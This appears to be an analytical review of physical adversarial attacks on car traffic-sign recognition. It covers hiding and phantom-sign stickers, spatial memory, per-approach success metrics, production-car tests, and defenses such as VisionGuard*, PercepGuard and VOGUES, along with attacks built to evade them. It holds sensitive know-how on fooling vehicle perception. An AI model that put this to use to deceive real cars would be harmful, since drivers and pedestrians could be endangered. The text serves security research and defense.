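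In 2024, Wang, Xie and colleagues revisited the question with spatial memory, which keeps a detected sign until the car has passed its position. They concluded that earlier attacks may not be effective against a whole traffic sign recognition (TSR) system that includes this memory, even when the attacker knows the model completely. With spatial memory, it no longer matters if the tracker misses a sign after confirming it, so an attacker can hide the sign only by preventing confirmation.

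Some researchers now routinely test both the detector and the car's behavior. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) puts patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA simulator, then checks the detector's output and, separately, whether the car changes its motion and stops.

The closest thing to a replication is a different group's use of SysAdv to test a defense. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) printed a SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and filmed it from a vehicle approaching from 20 m. Without a defense, the patch had no effect on their YOLO detector between 20 and 12 m. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, all frames between 8 and 4 m, and 46% of frames within 4 m. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure beyond 12 m to the camera not capturing enough of the pattern.

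This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 recordings, in which SysAdv was strongest far away. It is much less dangerous at 30 mph. The car takes about twelve frames to go from 20 to 12 m, easily enough for a tracker to confirm the sign before the braking point at 15 m. The patch could still matter if the car stopped braking once the tracker lost the sign. The two groups used different cameras and possibly different ranges of sizes, and a pattern computed for a certain size in pixels will work at a different distance through a different lens.

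In a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, a camera with a wider view, moving at 20 km/h, recorded new versions of the patch at ten frames a second. With no defense, the patches succeeded in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames. These rates match 22 of 29 frames and 23 of 32, or about three seconds of driving each, so they may come from only one approach per patch.

Wu and colleagues also tested whole stops, with the driving software OpenCDA connected to CARLA. The simulated car started to stop once the detector had found the sign in at least three frames, two of them consecutive, within a short window. With an ordinary sign, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the SysAdv patch and no defense, its performance worsened rapidly as the speed rose. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops when the researchers matched the patch's brightness to the simulated surroundings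 by 60%, and more than 10% when they matched it completely.

This supports the 2023 finding that a SysAdv patch can get past a rule that requires several detections, but it is hard to reconcile with the group's own footage. At 40 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car records 14 frames as it goes from 20 to 12 m from the sign, where the printed patch had no effect, and it needs only three detections. The simulated patch must have worked from farther away than the printed one, or the detector must have found signs later in the simulator than on the road. Like Wang, Luo and colleagues before them, Wu and colleagues filmed real signs but braked a simulated car, so neither experiment measured how often a real car would run the sign.

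## What happened when altered signs were shown to cars on sale?

The cars mostly displayed the right sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four popular car models past signs altered with published hiding attacks, and the attacks hid the sign in six of 90 drives. The researchers suspect that much of this resistance comes from spatial memory, which three of the four cars had. The same memory should make it easier to trick a car into displaying a sign that isn't there.

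### Ninety drives in sunshine

Earlier tests on production cars had covered one model each, and some teams did not name it. Wang and colleagues chose four models from leading brands, which they say account for at least 33.2% of the traffic sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To keep the makers anonymous, they published a list of five models, including one decoy, and did not reveal which car gave which result.

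The team picked RP2, the nested pattern and the pattern by Jia and colleagues because they were the only hiding attacks whose designers had shown that physical patterns transfer to unknown models. The cars' software is closed, so the team computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The team tested 30 combinations, which works out to five pairings of car and sign, presumably because some cars read only one of the two signs.

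The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, between 1 and 4 pm on sunny days, with a light meter reading 25,000 to 30,000 lux. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the correct sign.

The attack succeeded in all three drives in two combinations and never succeeded in the other 28. The overall rate of 6.7% is far below the transfer rates in the original papers, which average 51.6%. Jia and colleagues had also reported fooling a 2021 production car, but Wang and colleagues conclude that this result does not carry over to cars in general. The two successes still matter because an attacker without inside knowledge of the software fooled a car from a leading brand every time. Wang and colleagues write that, on that function, the car was much more vulnerable than the academic models.

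### A sign remembered for a minute

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team tested what a car does after a sign disappears. They showed a stop sign for one second, hid it, and waited 60 seconds. Three of the four cars were still displaying it. The sign vanished from the display only after the car had passed the place where it had stood. (The car must have been standing still during the wait, since even at 5 mph it would have covered 134 m in a minute.)

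An ordinary tracker cannot do this, because its memory lasts about three seconds at most. The three cars evidently store the sign's type and its position on the road, and delete the entry once they have passed that position. The sign was visible to the cars for only one second, so storing it takes no longer than that.

Such a memory is useful because a roadside sign leaves the camera's view several metres before the car reaches it, and a truck can block the view much sooner. Without the memory, a car would have no record of a stop sign just before the stop line.

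### One reading is enough

Once a car with spatial memory has accepted a reading of a sign, it keeps that reading until it has driven past, whatever later frames show. With a vote, later frames still count, so ten clear views at close range can overturn a mistake made at 50 m.

The car therefore applies the k-of-m rule across time windows with k = 1, the setting that makes hiding attacks hardest to carry out and phantom attacks easiest.

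The cars may still check for agreement between frames within a window, comparing up to a second's worth, or about 20, before they store a sign. At 30 mph that would be a consensus distance of 13.4 m. Wang and colleagues did not find out how much of the second each car needs.

Their slides give the simplest example of how spatial memory changes published success rates. In it, an attack fails in every frame of the first half of an approach and works in every frame of the second half. Its per-frame success rate is 50% whether it is a hiding attack or an appearing attack. With the memory, the hiding attack succeeds in 0% of approaches and the appearing attack in 100%.

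### From frames to approaches: SysHA and SysAA

Few laboratories can buy a row of cars, so Wang and colleagues worked out how to estimate the per-approach success rate from per-frame measurements. Their formulas use these quantities:

- d is the distance from which the detector can find an ordinary sign.
- n is the number of distance bands in which the researchers measured the attack, and fᵢ is the per-frame success rate in band i.
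- v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign.
- m = d/(v × t) is the number of memorisation windows in the approach, meaning the number of separate chances the car has to store a sign.

A hiding attack has to succeed in every window, so its chances multiply:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n), multiplied over i = 1 to n

The exponent m/n is the number of windows per band. If a band contains two windows, the attack has to succeed twice there, and the formula squares the band's success rate. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every window:

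SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n), multiplied over i = 1 to n

When a hiding and an appearing attack have the same per-frame rates, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because hiding must succeed in every window while appearing needs to succeed in only one. A sign normally stays in view for at least two to five seconds and the car needs at most one second to store it, so the researchers calculate with two to five windows. At a per-frame rate of 50%, two windows give 25% for hiding and 75% for appearing, and five windows give 3.1% and 96.9%, as in the earlier table for k = 1. The gap is narrower for stronger attacks. At a per-frame rate of 90%, five windows give 59% for hiding and over 99.9% for appearing.

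### The published attacks, measured again

Wang and colleagues printed the attacks, filmed them outdoors at distances from 30 m down to the sign, and applied both formulas. The table shows the white-box results for hiding a stop sign. Its last column is a separate calculation, explained below.

| Attack and detector | Average per frame | Weakest 5 m band | SysHA | Hidden from 30 m to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
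| RP2, YOLOv2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 65% |
| Nested pattern, YOLOv3 | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% | 99% |
| Jia pattern, YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 1% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. A car with spatial memory needs to detect the sign only once, so the attack is much weaker than its long-range results suggest.

The 56.8% seems to come from the same recordings as the 71.2% that Wang, Luo and colleagues reported for RP2 in 2023. Adding three more distance bands beyond 30 m, with the sign missed in every frame, raises the average from 56.8% to 71.2%. Those bands don't affect SysHA, because a band with a success rate of 100% multiplies the result by one.

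The team tested each pattern on six detectors it had not been computed for. These transfer results are closer to what a car on sale would face.

| Transfer attacks | RP2 | Nested pattern | Jia pattern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame rate in the original paper | 18.9% | 46.1% | 89.8% | 51.6% |
| Per-frame rate, measured again | 42.6% | 38.9% | 35.7% | 39.1% |
| SysHA | 14.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 12.6% |

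The 12.6% is much closer than the per-frame rates to the 6.7% that the team measured on the road. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that spatial memory may explain the cars' resistance.

For appearing attacks, the formulas raise the success rate. The nested pattern exists in both forms, which allows a direct comparison.

| Nested pattern | Per frame | Per approach (SysHA or SysAA) |
|---|---|---|
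| Hiding, known detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing, known detector | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding, transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

On a known detector, the hiding version looks three times as strong as the appearing version when counted by frames, but the appearing version is about twice as strong when counted by approaches. In the transfer test, the appearing version is five times as strong by approaches.

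Nesting also improved SysAA less than the per-frame rate for an appearing version of RP2. The average per-frame rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, while SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%. SysAA had little room to rise because the simpler poster already worked in every frame between 5 and 10 m, and one such stretch is enough for SysAA.

### What the formulas assume

Each published SysHA is an average over three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and twenty possible values of t, from 0.05 seconds to one second. For the nested pattern at 30 mph, the formula gives about 0.1% if the car memorises a sign within one frame and about 70% if it needs a full second. The 45.1% lies between these and may not describe any actual car. The experiment established only an upper limit of one second for t.

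The product also treats the windows as independent, but they are no more independent than the frames in a vote. The true rate can be bounded without this assumption. If windows are 5 m long (a t of 0.37 seconds at 30 mph), each distance band is one window. The nested pattern's band rates are 84.6%, 56.6%, 82.0%, 99.2%, 100% and 100%, and their product is 39%. An attack cannot hide the sign in all windows more often than in its weakest one, so the true rate is at most 56.6%. It is at least 22.4%, which is the rate if no approach has failures in more than one band.

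The same reasoning is much more conclusive for the other two attacks. The success rate cannot exceed 10.0% for RP2 or 3.1% for the Jia pattern, however strongly the windows depend on each other. The published rate for the Jia pattern is higher, at 5.2%, because it includes longer windows, in which weak and strong bands average out. The finding that these two attacks rarely survive spatial memory therefore holds even if the windows are not independent. For appearing attacks, dependence between windows lowers the success rate, but never below the rate in the best band.

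SysHA's formula also assumes that the attack either works in every frame of a window or fails in every frame, because it uses the share of frames in which the attack works as the chance that it succeeds over the whole window. Suppose a car needs four detections in a row to store a sign, and the attack hides the sign in a random half of the frames. A four-frame window then produces those detections only 6% of the time, so the hiding attack succeeds 94% of the time, while the formula gives 50%. SysHA therefore underestimates hiding attacks when the missed detections are scattered across frames.

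### Remembering a sign too late

SysHA measures whether the car stores the sign at any point before passing it. That measure suits a speed limit shown on the dashboard, but the car has to store a stop sign while it still has room to brake. Even hard braking from 30 mph takes 15 m.

The last column of the first table multiplies the hiding rates for only the three 5 m bands between 30 and 15 m. The nested pattern hides the sign from YOLOv3 throughout that stretch 99% of the time. A car with spatial memory would then usually store the stop sign at 15 m or less, show it on the display, and roll past the line. Measured by SysHA, the attack fails in more than half of approaches, but measured by braking distance, it almost always succeeds.

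In the other two rows, the 65% for RP2 is no better than leaving the sign unaltered, because YOLOv2 missed an ordinary stop sign in 68.7% of frames between 15 and 20 m in the 2023 recordings. The Jia pattern fails by either measure, because YOLOv5 recognised the altered sign in nearly every frame between 15 and 20 m.

The nested pattern's result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements. In 2023, YOLOv3 detected the sign with that pattern in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, but in the newer measurements it detected the sign in 0.8%. A different print or camera could be the cause, and either would mean that a pattern's strength at the critical distance depends on details an attacker may not control.

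Distance limits appearing attacks too. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues placed the nested appearing pattern beside the road. The car never stopped for it in ten runs, although SysAA gives 87.6% for the same attack. The detector recognised the pattern only from about 15 m, too late to affect the driving software's decision, so a car may show a false sign on its dashboard without braking for it. Ma and colleagues' own pattern, which the detector recognised from as far as 30 m, made the car stop in all ten runs.

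### Does spatial memory explain why the cars resisted?

The four cars give the explanation little support. The one car without spatial memory resisted every attack, and a car with it was fooled, so spatial memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting these patterns. Four cars are also too few to separate the effect of spatial memory from other differences between manufacturers.

The scoring may explain part of the puzzle. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign, and a car without spatial memory can also display it briefly. Recognizing the sign once would then defeat the attack on any car, and spatial memory would not change the number of failed attacks.

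Speed also matters, because the researchers calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 mph but drove at 5 mph. At 5 mph, a car 30 m from the sign has 13.4 seconds, or at least 13 one-second windows, in which to store it. At 30 mph it has about two windows.

| Success in each one-second window | Survives the approach at 5 mph | Survives the approach at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (typical transfer attack) | about 3 in a million | 12% |
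| 80% | 5% | 61% |
| 95% | 50% | 89% |
| 99% | 87% | 98% |

At 5 mph, a hiding attack almost always fails unless it is close to perfect at every distance. This fits the road results, where every combination gave either three successes or none. The 28 failures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary traffic. A sticker that works in 80% of windows would very probably have failed all three drives at 5 mph, but it would hide the sign in most approaches at 30 mph. For appearing attacks, the slow drives would have been an easy test.

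The simplest explanation is that most patterns did not transfer. A carmaker's network has a different design and different training images from YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, so it may not make the same mistakes. Telling this apart from the effect of spatial memory would require the car's reading in each frame, but the dashboard shows only the final result.

### How much can three drives prove?

A pattern that succeeds in only 37% of approaches will succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence, three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 100%, and three failures with anything from 0% to 63%. One combination's result by itself barely distinguishes a reliable attack from an occasional one.

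Taken together, the 28 combinations that never worked had no successes in 84 drives, which puts their average success rate below about 3.5% if the drives were independent. None of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, meaning one or two successes in three drives. An attack with a 50% success rate would give a mixed result three times out of four, so if many of the combinations had middling success rates, some should have given mixed results.

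The results could also be uniform because all three drives of a combination probably used the same print in the same place under much the same sun. If the print or the conditions that afternoon decided the outcome, the second and third drives only repeated the first. By the formula for effective sample size, three drives with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as one and a half independent drives. Testing a fresh print or driving on a cloudy morning would therefore be more informative than a fourth drive under the same conditions.

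Spatial memory can also make one drive affect the next. If a car still has the sign in memory from the last run, it will display the sign on the next, regardless of what the camera detects. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the car away from the site after each run and checking that the sign is no longer in its memory. Without that step, a hiding attack looks weaker than it is and an appearing attack looks stronger.

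Showing that an attack rarely works takes many more drives. It takes 59 failures in a row to show that the true success rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Testing 30 combinations to even the 5% standard would take 1,770 drives, which may be why nobody has done it.

### Phantom signs on two production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on cars, so their claim about appearing attacks rests on the formula and on public detectors. In a November 2025 study, Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks on two production cars from leading brands, using 60 cm posters with the generated patterns. One car could not read stop signs, so the posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign for one car and a "children crossing" sign for the other.

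The team drove each scenario ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead of the car or off to the side. A passenger in the back watched the dashboard and the central screen. The team followed the procedure for clearing the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed the phantom sign in 97% of drives.

If that is 29 drives out of 30, the true rate under those conditions is probably above 85%, and the result is much firmer than three out of three. It fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier on cars with spatial memory, but does not confirm it, because the pattern was so strong that memory hardly mattered. In filmed tests with a public detector, the speed limit poster worked in 97.7% of frames in sunshine, so a car that took a simple majority vote would have accepted it too.

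A weaker phantom would be a better test. The stop sign poster worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, but Ma and colleagues expect that it would still succeed every time on a car with spatial memory. If the poster worked at that rate in every window, the SysAA formula would give a success rate of 73% for two windows and 96% for five. The formula gives 100% only if the poster works perfectly at some distance. The team did not drive the cars at night.

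### Carmakers' replies and later tests

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the companies before publication, but no carmaker appears to have responded publicly. The announcement by UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, includes no statement from a manufacturer. Ma and colleagues also did not name the brands they tested. Leaving out the names protects drivers of the vulnerable models, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the drives or checking whether a software update has fixed the problem.

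The announcement overstates the results. It describes stickers that confuse "self-driving vehicles" and mentions Waymo's robotaxis, but the researchers read the displays of ordinary cars driven at walking pace. It also warns of emergency braking and speeding, which the tests did not measure. It is more careful about spatial memory, which lead researcher Ningfei Wang says makes hiding a sign harder and faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

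Newer studies have mostly gone back to counting the images in which an attack works. For *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), researchers filmed altered signs from a car approaching from 30 m at 10 and 30 km/h, and reported the share of frames in which the attack worked. They could not drive faster. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, also used infrared light, and tested image classifiers, not cars on sale, at 5 to 20 m.

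The infrared drives show how much information counting frames leaves out. The approach lasts 10.8 seconds at 10 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h. If an attack must succeed in every one-second window and has a 90% chance in each, it succeeds in 32% of the slow approaches and 68% of the fast ones. Neither SysHA nor SysAA covers misclassification attacks, where the outcome also depends on whether the car keeps its first or last reading.

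## Can disagreement or a second check reveal an altered sign?

A vote returns the wrong label when a sticker fools the classifier in most frames, and a car with spatial memory keeps any wrong reading it stores. A warning system only has to notice that something is wrong with the sign. It can do this even when every frame gives the same wrong label, if it has a second measurement that the sticker has not corrupted. Researchers have tried basing this second measurement on a brightened copy of the same frame, the object's path through the image, or its visible parts.

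### Voting on flags instead of labels

*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* introduces VisionGuard*, which relies on the fact that a misreading caused by a sticker is often sensitive to small changes in the image. Brightening a photograph of an ordinary stop sign should barely change the classifier's output, but brightening one of an altered sign often changes it a lot.

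1. The classifier reads the frame and gives each sign type a probability.
2. The software makes a brightened copy of the frame.
3. The classifier reads the copy.
4. The software measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and flags the frame if the distance exceeds a threshold.
5. A majority vote over the flags of the last T frames decides whether to raise the alarm.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

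D(g, g′) = Σ g(c) × ln(g(c) / g′(c)), summed over all sign types c

Here g(c) is the probability of type c in the original frame and g′(c) is its probability in the brightened copy. The software calculates D in both directions and keeps the smaller value. Suppose the classifier gives an altered stop sign 95% for "speed limit" and 5% for "stop", then gives the brightened copy 40% for "speed limit" and 60% for "stop". The two distances are 0.70 and 1.14, and the smaller one exceeds the researchers' threshold of 0.43 for their American sign classifier. If brightening lowers the probability of "stop" for an ordinary stop sign from 95% to 85%, the distance is 0.05.

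When T is 10, the voting rule as printed adds up eleven flags but divides by ten, so five flags out of eleven are enough to raise an alarm. This makes an alarm slightly more likely.

The researchers put RP2 stickers on stop, yield and 35 mph signs and filmed them with a phone at 30 frames a second. The videos last 12 seconds on average and start about 15 m from the sign, so the camera approaches at walking pace. At that distance, a car going 30 mph would already have to be braking hard to stop at the sign.

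The classifier read the attacked stop signs correctly in 1.6% of frames. If the frames were independent, a five-frame vote on its labels would return "stop" about once in 25,000 times. VisionGuard* detected the attack on the same signs in 97.3% of frames without voting, and in 99.8% with a vote over ten or more past frames.

Most of that success came from the brightening, and the vote added 2.5 percentage points. Voting helped much more with a classifier trained on German signs, raising detection of attacked stop signs from 77.2% in single frames to 97.2% over the whole video.

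### What an alarm is worth

An alarm marks the sign as suspect but does not identify it as a stop sign, so the car still has to choose a response, such as slowing down or asking the driver to look.

False alarms limit how strongly a car can respond to a suspected attack. With the American classifier, VisionGuard* wrongly flagged clean stop signs in 12.6% of single frames and in 7% of frames when it voted over the whole video. The whole-video vote wrongly flagged clean speed limit signs 1.4% of the time and never wrongly flagged yield signs. If one stop sign in 10,000 carried an adversarial sticker and the 7% rate applied to whole approaches, the car would raise about 700 false alarms for each real one. Slowing briefly might be tolerable at that rate, but an emergency stop would not be.

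The tests also compared only clean signs with attacked ones, so they do not show whether VisionGuard* would flag the many real signs that carry harmless stickers, dirt or graffiti.

### When a longer window makes things worse

VisionGuard* can use any single-frame detector, so the researchers also ran the same vote with two detectors besides its own. One compares the network's internal activity with its activity on training images. The other coarsens and smooths the image to remove noise, then checks whether the label changes. Both were designed for altered image files or unfamiliar inputs, not for stickers. The table shows how often each verdict was right with the American classifier.

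| Detector and sign | Single frame | 10 past frames | 30 past frames | Whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening, attacked stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Brightening, attacked yield | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| Noise removal, attacked speed limit | 34% | 33% | 26.6% | 11.2% |
| Noise removal, clean speed limit | 48.2% | 44.2% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Training activity, attacked yield | 34% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

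The noise-removal detector does badly on speed limit signs because smoothing removes fine noise but not a sticker several centimetres wide. The label stays the same after smoothing, so the detector reports a clean sign. It is right in only 34% of single frames, and voting over a whole video lowers that to 11.2%. Under the jury theorem, voting lowers accuracy when individual answers are usually wrong, and the same applies to labels when the classifier is usually wrong.

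On attacked yield signs, brightening gave the right verdict in 86.3% of single frames, but the whole-video vote lowered this to 83.3%. With single-frame accuracy so far above one half, voting could not have lowered it if errors were independent between frames. The lower figure is five sixths, which would result if the vote were right throughout five videos and wrong throughout a sixth. The training-activity detector was also erratic on clean yield signs, scoring 61.8% with single frames, 82.4% with three past frames and 51.8% with ten. Mistakes seem to cluster by video, so a detector that is right in most frames overall can still be wrong in most frames of one approach to a sign.

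### How long does the window have to be?

The researchers prove that a vote over enough frames is more accurate than detection from a single frame. Let p be the chance that the detector is right on one frame, and L the number of frames in the vote.

1. On average, L × p verdicts are right. The vote fails only if fewer than L/2 are, a shortfall of at least L(2p − 1)/2.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of independent results can stray from its average, puts the chance of such a shortfall at no more than 2e^(−L(2p−1)²/2).
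3. The vote is better than one frame if this limit is below 1 − p, the single-frame error rate. Solving for L gives

L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.6 the formula gives about 80.5 frames, and for p = 0.9 about 9.4. The paper states 40.24 and 4.69, about half as many. The derivation supports the formula, so the researchers probably dropped the leading factor of 2 when they calculated the examples and drew their graph.

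The formula gives a window length that is certain to be enough, but neither pair of numbers is a minimum, and much shorter windows usually work. With three independent frames, the majority is right 64.8% of the time at p = 0.6 and 97.2% of the time at p = 0.9. A designer who mistook the bound for a requirement would wait for 81 frames at p = 0.6. At 20 frames a second and 30 mph, a car would travel 54 m in that time, which is more than the range of the best detector in the earlier braking example.

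The theorem's two conditions matter much more than the exact length. The frames must be independent, but successive views of one sign are not. Also, p must exceed one half for the particular sign and sticker in front of the car, which an average over many signs does not guarantee.

### A pattern that survives brightening

The attacker in these tests designed the stickers only to fool the classifier. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew that the car would also check a brightened copy of the image.

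Such an attacker could add the detector's own brightening to the simulated views in expectation over transformation. That would push the search towards patterns that get the same wrong label in both copies, so that the software raises no flag. RP2 also uses photographs taken in varied conditions, yet VisionGuard* caught its stickers, so ordinary robustness to light is not enough to evade detection. It is unknown whether optimizing for the brightening itself would be enough, and the 99.8% figure does not measure this.

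### Comparing the label with the motion

AdvIT, a 2019 defense, estimates how each part of the picture shifts from one frame to the next (optical flow) and treats inconsistencies as a sign of tampering. This suits noise added to a video file, but a printed patch moves with the object it is stuck to, so its flow is consistent. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) argue in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that this is AdvIT's weakness, though they did not test AdvIT themselves.

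Their own system, PercepGuard, examines the tracker's output instead of the pixels. A car in front stays near the middle of the image in a wide box, while a pedestrian on the pavement has a tall, narrow box that drifts outwards. PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of each new box into a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network classifies the track as a car, pedestrian or other object, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label.

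The main version was trained on dashcam recordings of bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. It raised false alarms on 5% of unaltered objects and needed about five frames. Man and colleagues convert the five frames to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but they describe the recordings as having five frames a second. At that rate, five frames cover about a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 13 m. The network would probably need retraining to work in 0.17 seconds, since objects move much less between frames at the higher rate.

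They then attacked PercepGuard with patches meant to turn a car into a pedestrian. One group of attackers knew nothing of the check. The other had full knowledge of it and searched for a patch that would make the detector report a pedestrian and also make the altered boxes look like a pedestrian's track to the second network.

| Attacker | Data available to the check | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
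| Does not know the check | Boxes only | 99.6–100% |
| Knows it, patch of 20 × 20 pixels | Boxes only | 98.7% |
| Knows it, patch of 60 × 60 pixels | Boxes only | 85.7% |
| Knows it, can alter over half the image | Boxes only | 42.4% |
| Knows it, patch of 60 × 60 pixels | Boxes and speeds | 99.4% |
| Knows it, also falsifies the car's speed reading | Boxes and speeds | 85.3% |
| Knows it, also falsifies speed and laser data | Boxes and speeds | 72.7% |

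The images were 416 pixels square, so even the larger patch covered only about 2% of the picture. It worked by making the detector draw a tall box where a wide one belonged. Speed data closed most of that gap. An object that stays the same distance ahead of a car doing 40 mph is not walking, whatever the shape of its box. (The rows with speed data come from a driving simulator, which is an easier world than the recordings in the other rows.)

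The attackers could also recompute the patch for every frame, as a screen would allow. A printed sticker keeps the same pattern as the car approaches, so detection rates for stickers of the same size would, if anything, be higher than these.

In road tests, the team mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck, and in other runs used a projector in the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for the pedestrian on the screen. The team also displayed stop signs, and PercepGuard caught every one that the detector detected, because a stop sign does not normally move along the road ahead of the car.

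### Comparing the object with its parts

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks the tracker's boxes against the output of pose estimation, which finds key points, such as a person's head and limbs or a vehicle's wheels and bumpers, and groups them into one set per object. VOGUES then tries to pair each box with exactly one set of the same class. A box and a set can be paired only if they overlap by at least half, on the same measure that SORT uses to match boxes.

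If an attacker deletes an object from the detector's output, a set of parts is left without a box. If the attacker changes the object's class, the parts and the box don't match, as when a car's parts are paired with a box labelled pedestrian. VOGUES raises an alarm in either case. Even when all the parts and boxes match, a recurrent network predicts how the parts should move and raises an alarm if their actual movement differs too much. The extra steps take about 0.07 seconds a frame on a laptop, during which a car at 30 mph travels roughly a metre.

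VOGUES caught 99.49% of digital attacks on pedestrians and 100% on vehicles when the attacker did not know about the defense. In physical tests, it caught every successful attack on pedestrians and about 91% of those on vehicles. Its false alarm rate was 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance cameras. The paper also reports a combined rate of 3.29%, which cannot be right because it has to lie between the other two.

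According to the abstract of the VOGUES paper, an attacker who knows the defense needs perturbations 30 times stronger than those used in earlier attacks on trackers, but the experiments report perturbations 49.9% stronger on average. Without the network that checks movement, the increase was 21.9%. An attacker who could change the image without limit always succeeded. When Muller and colleagues allowed changes only on surfaces that a projector could reach in a simulated street, the success rate fell by only 15%.

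On real roads, VOGUES caught every attack that tried to evade it, which the team attributes largely to the cost of projectors. Theirs was too weak, and one bright enough would cost about $13,000 for attacks at night and $375,000 for attacks in daylight. This reasoning doesn't apply to stickers, because a print reflects the sunlight that washes out a projection, so a strong printed pattern costs no more than a weak one.

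### One roadside sign moves like another

The tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES did not require either system to tell one sign from another, so they did not include the classic attack on signs, in which a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit. PercepGuard's simulator data puts all traffic signs in a single class, and Man and colleagues argue that coarse categories are enough for safety. The comparison in the VOGUES paper does use stop signs, but the attack causes them to be classified as pedestrians. VOGUES caught 98.48% of these cases and PercepGuard caught 99%.

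A fixed sign's box depends only on its size and its position relative to the car, so motion across frames cannot distinguish two signs of the same size on the same post. If a sticker turns a 100 km/h limit into 40, the boxes stay the same in every frame, and even perfect speed data would not reveal the change.

Checking the parts of a sign doesn't help much either. To extend VOGUES to signs, Muller and colleagues propose defining a sign's components by its corners, but a sticker in the middle of the sign doesn't change the corners. The next table shows the consequences. Only the entries marked as tested come from experiments.

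| Attack | Motion check | Corner check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign read as a pedestrian | Alarm (tested) | Alarm (tested) |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | No alarm | No alarm if all signs form one class |
| One speed limit read as another | No alarm | No alarm |
| Poster by the road read as a sign | No alarm | No alarm |
| Picture of a stop sign on a moving truck | Alarm (tested) | No alarm |
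| Stop sign hidden from the detector | Nothing to check | Alarm possible |

The last row may be the most useful for signs. PercepGuard needs a track, which a hidden sign doesn't have. A corner finder could still report eight corners where the detector has drawn no box, unless the sticker fools both networks. Muller and colleagues demonstrated this for deleted pedestrians and vehicles, but not for signs. They also say that VOGUES cannot detect objects that an attacker creates, because a good fake has believable parts.

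Rules about the sign itself address the problem more directly. KEMLP, a 2021 system by Gürel and colleagues, checks whether a sign's colour, text and shape fit its label. A stop sign must be an octagon, so an octagon classified as a speed limit is suspicious. In the comparison with stop signs and pedestrians, KEMLP caught 93.75% of attacks and raised no false alarms. Its shape rule would not detect a 100 sign altered to read as a 40, because both signs are round. The only remaining clue would be the text, which is where an attacker would put the sticker.

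A track does hold one more fact that matters for phantom signs. If the car has driven a distance s between two frames, and the sign has grown from w₁ to w₂ pixels, then its remaining distance is

d = s × w₁ / (w₂ − w₁)

If a sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels wide while the car drives 25 m towards it, the sign is now 25 m away. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, it is 60 × 25 / 2,000 = 0.75 m wide, the size of a normal stop sign. A picture of a stop sign that fills a 3 m advertising board would measure four times too large. This check needs no neural network, and a pattern on the board can't easily disturb it without distorting the detected box from frame to frame. But it only rules out phantom signs of the wrong size, and the posters that Ma and colleagues used to fool two production cars were 60 cm across, a plausible size for a real sign.

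### Both checks against an attacker who prepares for them

The strongest independent test of PercepGuard and VOGUES is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), an attack on person-following drones, which keep the person's bounding box at a constant size. When the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the tracker's box shrinks onto part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer to compensate.

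The team computed one set of patterns without considering any defense, and another set meant to pass the checks as well. For PercepGuard, the team required the shrunken box to keep a person's proportions. For VOGUES, the pattern also had to fool an object detector and make a pose estimator find the posture the person had held just before opening the umbrella.

| Alarm rate, averaged over four trackers | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
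|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack computed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard practically stopped working. The evasive patterns triggered it less often than ordinary driving scenes did in its own paper. VOGUES still raised an alarm in more than half of the cases, but a harmless umbrella triggered it more often, so an alarm was little evidence of an attack. Making the patterns evasive lowered the attack's success rate by about ten percentage points at most, and raised it against one tracker.

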